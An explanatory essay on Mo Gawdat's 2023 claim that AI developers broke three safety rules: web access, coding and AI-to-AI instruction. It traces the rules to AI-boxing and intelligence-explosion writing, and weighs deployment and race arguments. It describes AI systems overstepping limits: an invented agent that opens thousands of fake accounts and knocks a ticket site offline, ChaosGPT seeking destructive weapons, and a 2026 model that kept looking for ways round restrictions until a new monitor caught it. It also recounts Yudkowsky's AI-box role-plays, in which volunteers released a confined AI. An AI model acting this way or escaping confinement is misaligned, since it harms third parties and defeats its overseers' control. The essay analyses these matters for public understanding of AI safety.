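# Mo Gawdat's claim that AI developers broke basic safety rules

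## What did Gawdat say the industry had done wrong?

Mo Gawdat is an Egyptian author and former technology executive. In two podcast interviews in 2023 he said that the companies building artificial intelligence had ignored three precautions that everyone he knew had agreed on. They had put AI on the open internet, taught it to write code, and let AIs tell other AIs what to do.

Gawdat's authority comes mostly from his years at Google. According to the programme notes for one of the interviews, The Diary of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!* (2023), he joined in 2007 to start its emerging-markets business. He moved in 2013 to Google X, its lab for long-shot projects, became chief business officer there and left in 2018. He had written software since childhood, but these were business posts. He dates his alarm to an experiment at Google X in which robot arms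 spent weeks failing to pick up toys. One Friday an arm gripped a yellow ball, and by Monday all of them could. His book *Scary Smart* followed in 2021. In Walker Webcast's *Mo Gawdat*, the host summarised it as arguing that AI is here to stay, that it will outsmart humans and that bad things will happen. Gawdat proposes raising AI well, as parents raise a child.

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT writes one reply to each instruction, or prompt, that a person types. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, with little human input between steps. Most agents contain a language model like ChatGPT's, and software sends it most of its prompts. Gawdat used the word "agent" more narrowly, for an AI that instructs another AI.

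### The two statements

Gawdat gave a short version of this claim to the podcaster Steven Bartlett on 1 June 2023. He compared the moment to a game of Tetris in which the player has misplaced one block and can keep playing, but the rest of the game is harder. He then listed three things that "we always said" not to do "until we know what we're putting out in the world": put AIs on the open internet, teach them to program, and have agents work alongside them. He added that developers should first find a way to make certain that AI has people's best interests in mind. In this version, the industry's mistake was doing all three before the safety work, after which they would have been acceptable.

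Gawdat gave the full version of his claim in Young and Profiting's *Mo Gawdat* (2023), episode 241 of Hala Taha's business podcast, released on 28 August 2023. Taha asked which boundaries the industry had broken. Gawdat answered that everyone, which he immediately narrowed to "everyone I know", had been content to let AI develop in the lab as long as it did not cross three lines. He gave a reason for each line.

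Gawdat defended the internet rule by comparing AI with medicine. He said that a drug or supplement needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before people take it, and that nobody had checked ChatGPT in that way. (He was right about drugs, but the agency does not approve supplements before sale.) He knew the standard reply that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted to develop AI in public so that everyone could learn from it early. Gawdat called Altman a good person and said that the technology was developing faster than people were. He supported the code rule by pointing to how much code machines were already writing, and how well. He defended the agent rule by saying that it kept people in the process.

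The interviews differ most on when the rules would stop applying. In June, Gawdat required certainty about the AI's intentions. His drug comparison in August implies an easier test, since regulators approve medicines with known side effects when trials show that the benefits outweigh them. He applied that test only to the internet rule. He said a developer who does teach an AI to code should at least keep it off the open internet, and he named no exception to the rule against AIs instructing other AIs.

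Gawdat also did not name, in either passage, a person, meeting or document behind the agreement, although the physicist Max Tegmark had given a similar list that spring.

### Two meanings of "open internet"

When Gawdat compares ChatGPT to an unapproved medicine, he is objecting to its public release, which lets anyone use the model. When he later discusses the agent rule, he describes a system with live internet access, which lets the model itself read from and act on the internet. He says this system "has access to the entire worldwide web", writes its own code and can put new versions of itself anywhere.

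A company can release a chatbot to a hundred million people without letting it open web pages, or keep a model secret while letting it browse, log in and upload files. Drug-style approval would cover the public chatbot but not the secret model, which never reaches consumers. Cutting off live internet access would restrict only the secret model. Gawdat never separates public release from internet access, so it is hard to say what following the internet rule would have required.

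### Why the breaches are worse together

Gawdat worried most about combining live internet access, the ability to write code, and prompts written by software. He told Taha that "machines are telling machines to write code to serve the machines" across the whole web, and that people are not part of the cycle. Live internet access lets an AI reach other systems, and if it can also program, it can build whatever tool it lacks. When software writes the prompts, the next request can go out without anyone seeing the last answer.

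On The Diary of a CEO, he illustrated that last change by saying that Bartlett might prompt a model 200 times a day, while agents prompt it two million times an hour. He gave no source, and the second number sounds like rhetorical exaggeration. If it were accurate, agents would be prompting the model 240,000 times as often as Bartlett, or more than 550 times a second, and no team of people could read the replies.

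His own illustration was of someone who tells ChatGPT to keep writing code that makes money. He left out the details, but an invented case shows how it might go:

1. A person tells an agent to make money online, and goes to bed.
2. The agent prompts a language model for a program that buys concert tickets and resells them at a profit.
3. The model writes the program.
4. The agent runs it on a rented server, where it opens accounts and places real orders on real websites.
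5. An hour later the agent checks the balance and prompts the model for a version that earns more.
6. The new version opens thousands of accounts, because that gets round the limit on tickets per buyer, and the traffic knocks the ticket site offline.

The agent registers only that the balance has gone up. Nobody asked for the fake accounts, and nobody read the program that opened them.

Without live internet access, the program in this example would have stayed on one machine until a person moved it. A model that could not code could only have given advice about ticket resale. If a person had to write every prompt, the owner would have had to be awake and might have noticed what the second version did. Public release matters less, because a company could run the same chain on an unreleased model, but release lets many more people start one. Gawdat also asked who would be responsible for the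 damage and how anyone would find out where the code had come from.

The loop also troubled him because of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI helps to build a better one. He described agents to Bartlett as machines telling a model "how to become more intelligent", and he described AI to Taha as a nuclear bomb that can build other nuclear bombs. Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, also links automated coding to self-improvement in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*: "Nukes don't make better nukes, but AI does make better AI."

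Gawdat's version of this skips a step. He said that an AI able to write code can have its own children, "because it is made of code". Very little of a language model is code. Gawdat had told Bartlett that the code of a GPT model is about 2,000 lines long. The model's abilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, produced by a long and expensive training run. The agent in the ticket example has written a program, not another agent. To reproduce, it would have to copy its weights to another machine. To produce something better than itself, it would have to contribute to AI research, which is much harder than writing a ticket bot.

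Gawdat admitted that none of this had happened when he spoke in 2023. "For now, nothing went bad," he told Taha. He thought it very unlikely that things would stay that way, and asked whether humanity really had to wait for the virus before it stopped to think. He was predicting future harm from rules he said developers had already broken.

### His figures

Gawdat cited three figures to support the code rule. He said four of the top ten iPhone apps were "AI enabled, created by a machine", conflating apps that use AI with apps that AI wrote. The other two figures, on GitHub and on faster code, are wrong as he stated them, though both seem to come from real sources.

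He told Taha that in less than a year machines had written 41% of all the code on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share their work. The figure probably came from Emad Mostaque, then head of the AI company Stability AI, who gave the same number in the interview behind The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left*. Hot Air's *Learn to code?* (2023) discussed Mostaque's prediction about programmers on 5 July, nearly eight weeks before Gawdat's episode came out.

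Where Mostaque got the number is less clear. Companies were publishing figures in that range, but only for users of Copilot, GitHub's assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In 2022 GitHub put Copilot's share of its users' code files at 27% on average and 40% for Python projects, according to ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*. In February 2023 GitHub (2023) raised the average to 46%. Microsoft, its owner, said that 40% of the code Copilot users were checking in was AI-generated and unmodified, according to Bjarnason's *Here’s a ‘fun’ statistic. Microsoft says that among Copilot users* (2023). A share of Copilot users' code could easily have been mistaken for a share of all code. GitHub itself wrote, in the description of a chart in its post, that Copilot was generating "up to 46% of all code". The same confusion had arisen two years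 before, when GitHub had to clarify that a 30% figure covered some languages, not all code on the platform, according to The Next Web's *GitHub claims its AI assistant is helping devs* (2021).

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) later measured AI's share of new code directly in *Who is using AI to code?* They trained a classifier to distinguish Python functions that people had written before capable AI tools existed from matching versions written by language models, then ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub. They estimate that by December 2024, AI was writing 30.1% of the Python functions that US contributors added or substantially changed, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. The US share had been 5% in 2022, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary of the version published in *Science*.

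So the leading country had not reached 41% sixteen months after Gawdat said the whole of GitHub had. These figures are also shares of new work, while "all of the code on GitHub" includes everything people wrote before Copilot, which would lower the figure further. The study covers only open-source Python, but other languages would have to look very different for the claim to be true. The number 41% also appears in the study, as the rate of AI use among Americans who had just joined GitHub.

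Gawdat was right about the direction. By January 2026, Fortune (2026) was reporting claims by engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI that AI wrote 100% of their code.

Gawdat's figure for how often ChatGPT improves code changed between the interviews. He told Bartlett in June that ChatGPT makes human code two and a half times better 25% of the time. He told Taha that 75% of the code people gave ChatGPT to review came back two and a half times faster, then rounded that up to almost every time. He named no study, but the figures he gave Bartlett match the abstract of *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Madaan, Shypula and colleagues, 2023), which reports speed-ups of more than 2.5 times for over 25% of programs.

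The researchers tested Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and CodeGen, a smaller open model, but not ChatGPT. They collected examples for the models, each pairing a programmer's solution to a set problem with a faster one the same programmer submitted later. Each model then had to speed up 1,000 programs it had not seen. A rewrite counted only if it passed every unit test and ran faster by a statistically significant margin.

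With a single try per program, Codex managed this for about 14% of the Python programs and 2% of those in C++. With 32 tries, keeping the fastest one that worked, it reached 45.3% for Python and 13.0% for C++. The 25% figure therefore holds only for Python, and only when a model had at least 16 tries. Nothing in the study comes near 75%, which may be a reversal of the 25% figure. "Better" also overstates the result, since Madaan and colleagues measured running time on short exercises. The study is real evidence that language models could already improve on human code in early 2023, but it only weakly supports the claim Gawdat based on it, that machines were "becoming the absolute best developer on the planet", even with his qualification that he meant basic development.

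### What he did not claim

In The Diary of a CEO, Gawdat said that "the biggest threat facing humanity today is humanity in the age of the machines." He put the chance of killer robots chasing people through the streets at zero percent, because humans with such machines would do the killing first. He also said AI might destroy people on its own, either by accident, for instance by removing oxygen from the air to stop its circuits rusting, or by clearing humans out of a city to make room for data centers. He put the chance of these at zero percent too, at least for the next 50 to 100 years.

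Gawdat was not consistent about existential risk. He opened the same interview by calling AI the most existential challenge humanity will ever face, and told Taha both that an existential risk had some probability and that it was too improbable to be worth discussing. But his list of urgent dangers in Young and Profiting was fairly consistent: lost jobs, AI in the wrong hands, power concentrated in a few companies, and what he called the end of truth, meaning fakes that nobody can tell from the real thing. He was optimistic about the long run, and expected machines smarter than people to choose to protect life.

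The three rules don't match Gawdat's ranking of the dangers well. Keeping AI off the live internet and forbidding AIs to instruct each other guard against a system that acts without people, which is the danger he ranked low. A limit on public release would do more against fakes and criminal use, but it might also worsen the concentration of power, since only the companies that built the models would then be using them. Gawdat also did not believe that restraints could hold for long. He told Taha that it was arrogant to imagine controlling something a billion times smarter than its makers, and that the way to influence AI was to set it a good example while it was still young.

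## Where do the three rules come from, and had anyone agreed to them?

Five weeks before Gawdat spoke to Bartlett, Max Tegmark published a list much like his. Tegmark works on AI at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. Writing for TIME on 25 April, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, compared the public response to AI with a film in which people ignore an approaching asteroid. One of the responses he mocked was the belief that developers had already taken all necessary precautions. He answered with a "Don't-do-list" for powerful AI:

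- Don't teach it to code, because that makes recursive self-improvement easier.
- Don't connect it to the internet. It should learn only the minimum it needs to help people, and not how to manipulate them or gain power.
- Don't give it a public API (application programming interface), a connection through which anyone's software can send the model prompts. Criminals could build the model into their own programs.
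- Don't start an arms race, because racing developers put speed ahead of safety.

Tegmark concluded that the industry had violated all four and so had shown that it could not regulate itself. He attributed this to commercial and geopolitical pressure on company leaders rather than bad intentions, and he thought no company could pause alone.

### How close the two lists are

Tegmark's and Gawdat's lists both include the code rule and the internet rule. Tegmark's objection to a public API partly matches Gawdat's to public release, though an API opens a model to programmers' software, while anyone who can type can use a chatbot. Tegmark also lists the arms race, which Gawdat left out.

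Tegmark has no rule against AIs instructing other AIs. His API rule would have prevented some of this, since an outsider's agent needs a way to send prompts to the model. He also shared the worry behind the agent rule, writing that progress in AI was leaving "ever fewer humans in the loop, culminating in none".

Gawdat may have known Tegmark's essay. Both men describe an AI that removes oxygen from the air, to stop its circuits rusting in Gawdat's example and to reduce metallic corrosion in Tegmark's. The overlap is suggestive but doesn't prove that Gawdat borrowed anything. The list was also circulating elsewhere, and the actor George Takei went through all four items in his newsletter, in *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI*.

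Tegmark had given a different version in *The Case for Halting AI Development*, an episode of Fridman's podcast released on 13 April (Fridman, 2023). In a clip transcribed in *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he said safety researchers had warned for many years against teaching AI to write code and against letting it visit websites, download things and talk to people. The third rule, which he credited to Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, was never to teach AI about humans, especially human psychology. Tegmark said an AI could learn all it needed to cure cancer without reading Daniel Kahneman's book on cognitive biases. He thought social media companies had already broken this rule with recommendation algorithms that learn which posts keep people scrolling.

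The code rule and the internet rule are in all three versions. The rest of the list changes with the speaker and the occasion, as you would expect if the rules were loosely shared advice rather than a written agreement with a fixed text.

### The internet rule

The internet rule is the oldest of the three as safety advice. It comes from confinement, also called boxing, which means keeping an AI cut off from the outside world while people study it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years, described the idea in 2002. He had an imaginary sceptic ask why the AI couldn't be kept in sealed hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until they were convinced it was safe.

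Yudkowsky replied that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but that with a more intelligent one, the guards would be the weak point. He staged two role-plays that year to argue the case, playing the AI while a volunteer played the guard. Both volunteers let him out. He called the results strictly anecdotal.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) worked out the proposal in more detail. He wanted developers to build early AI inside simulated worlds, watch how it behaved, and widen its access only if they liked what they saw. They would first allow limited communication, and later they might connect the AI to the physical world and let it work on its own code. Gawdat's June version is similar, since he also said the restrictions should last until developers knew what they were releasing.

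Chalmers thought confining a superintelligence was "almost certainly impossible" and expected the method to be useful only with earlier systems. This makes the rule against connecting AI to the internet awkward to defend, because it is least reliable for the most dangerous systems. A defender can still argue that developers need the early period to learn about a system, and lose that chance if they connect it at once.

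The strictest form of Chalmers's proposal also kept outside information from reaching the AI. He warned that a very capable AI with access to human texts could learn a great deal about human psychology, which is close to the rule Tegmark credits to Russell. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, much of it from the web. By this standard, they had broken the rule during training, before the models could browse the internet or were released to the public.

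A milder form of confinement allows the AI only to answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, called such a system an Oracle AI and found that even this narrow approach "presents considerable challenges". ChatGPT was roughly an oracle at its launch because it could only write replies, but unlike a carefully confined oracle, it took questions from millions of people.

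Nick Bostrom, one of the paper's three authors, returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. John Danaher, who summarised the relevant chapter for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, reports that Bostrom considered cutting an AI off from the internet but doubted that the isolation could ever be perfect. Bostrom also saw a commercial problem, because a boxed AI can do less and some sponsors and developers might not accept that.

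These writers agreed that some isolation was sensible at the start, but they wrote mostly about why nobody should rely on it. Gawdat leaves out their doubts when he describes a line that everyone accepted.

### The code rule

The reasoning behind the code rule goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

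Good did not derive a ban from this. He opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is obedient enough to explain how people can control it, a condition that Tegmark quotes. His argument also starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything. A model that writes useful Python falls far short of that, so the argument needs an extra step to apply to it.

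Critics told Tegmark that language models were unlikely to improve themselves quickly. He replied that Good never assumed the improved machine would have the same design as the old one. A capable AI could look for a better architecture, much as people became more powerful by inventing printing and universities without growing bigger brains. On this view, coding is dangerous because AI research depends on it, even though a language model itself contains very little code. This answers part of the objection to Gawdat's remark about AI having children, but the argument still requires an AI good enough to do research.

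Tegmark had been thinking along these lines for years. His 2017 book *Life 3.0* begins with a story about a small team whose AI has one task, programming AI systems. The economist Robin Hanson recounts in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that the system redesigns its own software four times within five hours and becomes superhuman at the task.

*Superintelligence 13*, one week's discussion from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, includes a December 2014 proposal to ban teaching AI to program. A reader listed taboo subjects for an AI in development, among them weapons, lying, "perverse literature", chip design and structured programming languages. The reader argued that an AI that had never seen a line of code could not easily improve itself, and would not know how to attack computers if it reached the internet. Under the proposal, developers could shorten the list later. Another reader objected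 that the programming taboo might be impossible, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence.

Events supported the objection. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned to write simple programs from the code in its training text, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it programming. This ability was one reason OpenAI went on to build Codex, a version trained specifically on code. To obey the code rule, a developer would have had to filter code out of the training data and lose a good deal of ordinary technical writing with it.

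### The agent rule

The agent rule is the hardest to trace. The closest match in Chalmers is a maxim that the first AIs should place a negative value on creating successors. Like Gawdat's rule, it concerns AI acting on AI, but a model can instruct another model without creating a successor.

Some earlier writers saw interaction among AIs as a possible safeguard. Bostrom discussed making an AI cooperate with other AIs as a possible way to control it, according to Danaher's summary. Hanson argued, in work that the reading group discussed, that it mattered more for AIs to keep the peace among themselves through human institutions than to share human values. Computer scientists had by then spent two decades on programs that send each other requests, and in the 1990s they designed standard languages for this. Those programs were far simpler than a language model, but a general rule against machines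 instructing machines would have surprised the people who built them.

A closer match dates from the spring of 2023. A listener's notes on the Fridman interview, also titled *The case for halting AI development*, include a complaint that people were letting the most advanced AI systems "interact with each other and improve each other", with Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompts OpenAI's models, as the example. The wording may be the note-taker's own, and at least the example looks like a later addition. According to the same notes, Tegmark recorded the interview hours before his institute published its call for a pause. Auto-GPT came out after that call, on March 30.

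### What developers had signed

Everything so far is advice from researchers, philosophers and one anonymous reader, but developers did make public commitments about AI safety in these years. The best known are the 23 Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference that Tegmark's institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Thousands of people signed them, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI.

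The Asilomar principle on recursive self-improvement calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. It doesn't forbid such systems, and it doesn't cover a coding assistant for human programmers. None of the Asilomar principles requires developers to keep AI off the internet, keep it from learning to code, or stop it from instructing other AIs. If these had been settled rules, the principles would have been the obvious place to include them.

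The companies' own documents don't contain the three rules either. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Google published its AI principles that June, the year Gawdat left the company. Google ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, and said it would test AI in constrained environments "in appropriate cases". This was the closest either company came to promising confinement, and Google could decide which cases were appropriate. In his own book, *Scary Smart*, Gawdat put his hope in raising AI well, and a book couldn't have bound the industry to any rules.

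Gawdat left out the item on these lists that can best be called a broken promise, the rule against racing at the expense of safety. The Asilomar signatories said that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and OpenAI wrote its promise to stop competing because it feared a late race with no time for precautions. Tegmark's fourth "don't" was also about racing.

Gawdat had narrowed "everyone" to "everyone I know", which makes his claim more believable. Tegmark told Fridman about a tweet in which Yudkowsky recalled being mocked for worrying. His critics used to say that developers would obviously keep a really strong AI in a box and never connect it to the internet. If that was the common view, people in the industry could easily have felt that a rule existed, and nobody would have thought to ask for a formal agreement. In the 2014 reading group, a political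 scientist complained that the other readers kept writing "we" as though all AI engineers would behave in similar, benign ways. Gawdat also used "we" when he introduced his list to Bartlett with the words "We always said".

### When each line was crossed

Developers broke the rules over more than a decade, and not in the order Gawdat lists them. Takei dates ChatGPT's connection to the internet to 23 March 2023, but other systems had been online long before.

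| Date | What happened | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2010 | Carnegie Mellon University starts NELL, a program that reads web pages around the clock to collect facts | Live internet access, mostly for reading |
| March 2016 | Microsoft puts its chatbot Tay on Twitter, and withdraws it within a day after users teach it abuse | Live internet access and public release |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to selected programmers through an API | Tegmark's API rule, in part |
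| June to August 2021 | GitHub previews Copilot, which runs on Codex; OpenAI then offers Codex itself to selected programmers | Code rule |
| December 2021 | OpenAI presents WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web and follows links | Live internet access |
| November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Public release |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins that let ChatGPT use the web and other companies' services | Live internet access for a public chatbot |
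| 30 March 2023 | Auto-GPT appears | Agent rule |

NELL and Tay show how much depends on the kind of AI a rule is meant for. Nobody had much reason to confine NELL, which collected facts about cities and sports teams. Chalmers was writing about AI at the human level and above, and Tegmark's list is for "powerful AI". Gawdat set no threshold, so a developer accused of breaking the rules in 2021 could fairly answer that they did not yet apply. OpenAI used similar reasoning with WebGPT. It knew the argument for the internet rule but decided it was too early to follow it. It acknowledged that web access during training carried risks that would grow with capability, but judged the model nowhere near capable enough to exploit them.

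The agent rule was broken in a different way. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video-game company, created Auto-GPT. The program took a goal from its user, asked GPT-4 for the next step through OpenAI's API, carried out that step, and put the result into the next prompt. By default it stopped for the user's approval before each action, but users could turn this off.

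## Were developers wrong to break them?

Gawdat's claim reached a large audience, but no prominent researcher or AI company seems to have answered his list. The two hosts who heard it agreed with him. Steven Bartlett opened his episode by calling it probably the most important he had ever recorded. Hala Taha reran her Young and Profiting episode about eight months later, as *Ex-Google Officer Mo Gawdat Warns About the Dangers of AI*, and said it had been one of her most popular of the year. Neither host asked who had agreed to the rules or why a developer might reject them.

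George Takei gave more reasons when he endorsed Tegmark's version of the list. He feared that AI-written code would improve until only machines understood it and people had to trust it. He also cited ChaosGPT, a bot whose anonymous user told it to be destructive and power-hungry, and which immediately searched the web for the most destructive weapons. This shows how little a malicious user needed, though a web search is not an attack. Takei then asked GPT-4 how to stop AI from harming humanity, because he believed powerful AI should help set its own boundaries.

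AI companies and their critics were meanwhile arguing about the same choices without mentioning Gawdat.

### Learning from public use

OpenAI defends public release as "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing successively stronger models so that problems show up while they are still small. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, argues that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also argues that society might have only one chance to get things right if it first met AI at full strength. In OpenAI's view, releasing weaker models first would let people find out what goes wrong and give governments time to regulate.

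That April, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said the company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but could not foresee in a lab every way that people would abuse a model. Offering the model through an API also let OpenAI watch for misuse and act on it. This partly answers Tegmark's rule against public APIs, since a company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off an abuser.

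Gawdat accepted the motive but objected to the speed. Scott Alexander made the same objection more fully in March 2023 in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that a company following this reasoning would release a model, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4, and nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

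OpenAI later made the claim more strongly. Its March 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI improves continuously, so each system teaches developers how to make the next one safe. It concludes from this that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", though it says some future models may need a restricted release. The strength of the argument depends on how closely each model resembles the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, doubted that resemblance when he spoke to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. He said the method works best with frequent releases and small changes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology grows exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm will respond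 too late.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, came closest to making Gawdat's comparison with medicine. He told Nolan that OpenAI was experimenting recklessly on the public in a way no other industry could.

OpenAI's best evidence for its method came in July 2026 and did not involve the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff tried out a model that works on its own for long periods and saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole course of the model's work. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

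So OpenAI was right that real use reveals things a lab test doesn't. But a few supervised employees were enough to reveal these, an arrangement closer to Chalmers's idea of widening access in stages than to the launch of ChatGPT. Public release teaches a company more about misuse, because employees are a poor substitute for millions of strangers, some of whom are looking for ways to cheat.

### Models too weak to need the rules

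Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, offered a different defence in July 2023, just after Meta announced that anyone could have its language model Llama 2 for free. He told the BBC that many warnings of existential threats concerned models that did not yet exist, ones that could think for themselves and reproduce. He said Meta's models worked like a giant autofill and had no autonomous intelligence (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...*). A month earlier, Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, had called a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable (Mollman, 2023, *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’*).

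Both men had models to promote, but Clegg's description was reasonable for 2023. Gawdat had said much the same to Bartlett on The Diary of a CEO, where he called a GPT model "not a very intelligent machine" that simply predicts the next word. (He also gave ChatGPT an IQ of 155.)

Gawdat's June version of the rules can withstand this objection because it depends on what developers know about a model, not on how strong the model is. Even a weak model needs checking, because that is how a developer finds out that it is weak. But Gawdat never said what developers would need to know, so OpenAI could reply that it had learned enough from six months of work on GPT-4.

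OpenAI had once behaved roughly as Gawdat wanted. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI released it in stages over the following months. Critics called the fears overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. By 2025 OpenAI was citing its handling of GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution. Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release and later led the company's policy research, objected. He said many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He thought the company was now setting a burden of proof under which it would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

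Clegg's description was out of date within three years. The model that OpenAI paused in 2026 had disproved a famous conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It also often kept looking for a way round restrictions that would usually have made earlier models give up. Alexander had anticipated the difficulty in 2023, when he imagined an oil company that promises to behave responsibly once climate change becomes a real threat. He asked whether that would happen at a single, easily noticed point, and why the company shouldn't start being careful sooner.

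### Could anyone have kept the rules?

In its open letter of March 2023, Tegmark's institute also proposed that labs and independent experts spend the six-month pause writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. If the labs would not pause, the institute said, governments should impose a pause.

Gawdat told Taha that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had answered that he couldn't stop without a guarantee that Meta, Amazon and everyone else would stop too. Even then, Pichai reportedly said, two kids in a garage in Singapore might build something that disrupted his business, and he was accountable to his shareholders. Gawdat called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs, Google's first and Meta's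 second.

| | Meta keeps the rules | Meta breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google keeps the rules | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Google breaks the rules | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Meta keeps the rules, Google gets 3 by keeping them and 4 by breaking them. If Meta breaks them, Google gets 0 by keeping them and 1 by breaking them. Google therefore breaks the rules in either case. Meta reasons the same way, so both break the rules and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping them.

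Pichai's own words, as quoted in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023), were milder and did not mention garages or shareholders. He asked what a pause by Google would mean if others carried on, and said there was no effective way to do it "without getting governments involved". That points to the standard way out of a prisoner's dilemma, in which an outside authority punishes whoever breaks the agreement.

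Gawdat doubted that anyone could police such an agreement. He told Taha that countries can detect each other's nuclear tests but not each other's AI development. Development of the largest models is easier to detect. Alexander reported an argument that training them takes enormous computers, which are slow to assemble and hard to hide. Kids in a garage couldn't train a GPT-4, though they could build a dangerous product on top of someone else's model.

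The race is a weaker excuse for a company that believes AI could cause a disaster. Suppose that when both companies break the rules, each gets −5 instead of 1. Google now does better by holding back, which gets it 0, even if Meta breaks the rules. To justify breaking them too, Google would have to argue that the disaster will come whatever Google does, or that the race will be safer with Google in the lead.

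Alexander gave the most persuasive version of the second argument, which is that responsible developers have a lead of perhaps two years and should go at full speed now to keep it. They could then use that lead to slow down later, when researchers have truly dangerous systems to study. He doubted this argument because leads in AI didn't last. Within months of OpenAI's advances in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models. He thought the research had only moved everyone forward together, leaving less time to prepare.

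Gawdat uses the race to explain the developers' conduct, but he told Taha that people could stop if they all agreed to, and that it was "really not that complicated". In *Broken Promises*, Gawdat (2025) asked readers not to blame "the geeks that built the technology", because corporate slogans had led many of them to believe they were improving the world. A fair test of the executives is whether they tried to get binding rules that would have let everyone slow down. Pichai said that AI was too important not to regulate. OpenAI wrote in February 2023 that coordination to slow down at critical moments would probably be important, then released GPT-4 the next month.

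Gawdat proposed a 98% tax on AI-powered businesses to slow them down and to fund support for displaced workers or safety research. The tax would leave companies with less money to spend on the AI race. But if careful and careless companies paid the same rate, breaking the rules would still be more profitable than following them. Companies in countries without the tax would also gain an advantage.

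Government pressure has since held back a public release. According to Quartz (2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, and the company at first limited it to 20 partners, with the government approving customers one at a time. This case involved one company, one model and only the public-release half of the internet rule, but it counts against the idea that nobody could have kept such a rule. The refusal to pause in 2023 also proves less than Gawdat suggests, because the letter asked labs to stop training larger models. A company could have kept training them without releasing ChatGPT on the web.

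### What the code rule and the agent rule would have cost

Gawdat enjoys the results of breaking the code rule. He told Taha that he had always loved designing algorithms but found writing the code annoying, and that a machine could now build a 15-page website in under a minute. In 2025 he said that he and two other software experts had built his start-up, Emma.love, with AI tools. HR Grapevine's *'100% crap'* (2025) reported his estimate that the project would once have needed 350 developers, a figure nobody has checked.

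Coding ability also helps defenders, who can't use a model to find and fix security flaws unless it has been trained on code. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems searched widely used open-source software for security flaws. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 that were already in the software.

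The agent rule has a similar drawback. Taken literally, it bars developers from having one model write thousands of test prompts for another, or letting a supervising model tell an agent to stop. In February 2023, OpenAI was already planning to use AI to help people evaluate and monitor more complex models. If agents exchange prompts faster than anyone can read them, as Gawdat feared, people need software to check them all.

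These benefits make a permanent ban hard to defend, but they don't rule out Gawdat's fallback, which was to deny open internet access to an AI that can code. An AI on an isolated machine can still look for flaws in a copy of a program. But much of the commercial appeal of agents lies in errands that need internet access, such as booking a flight.

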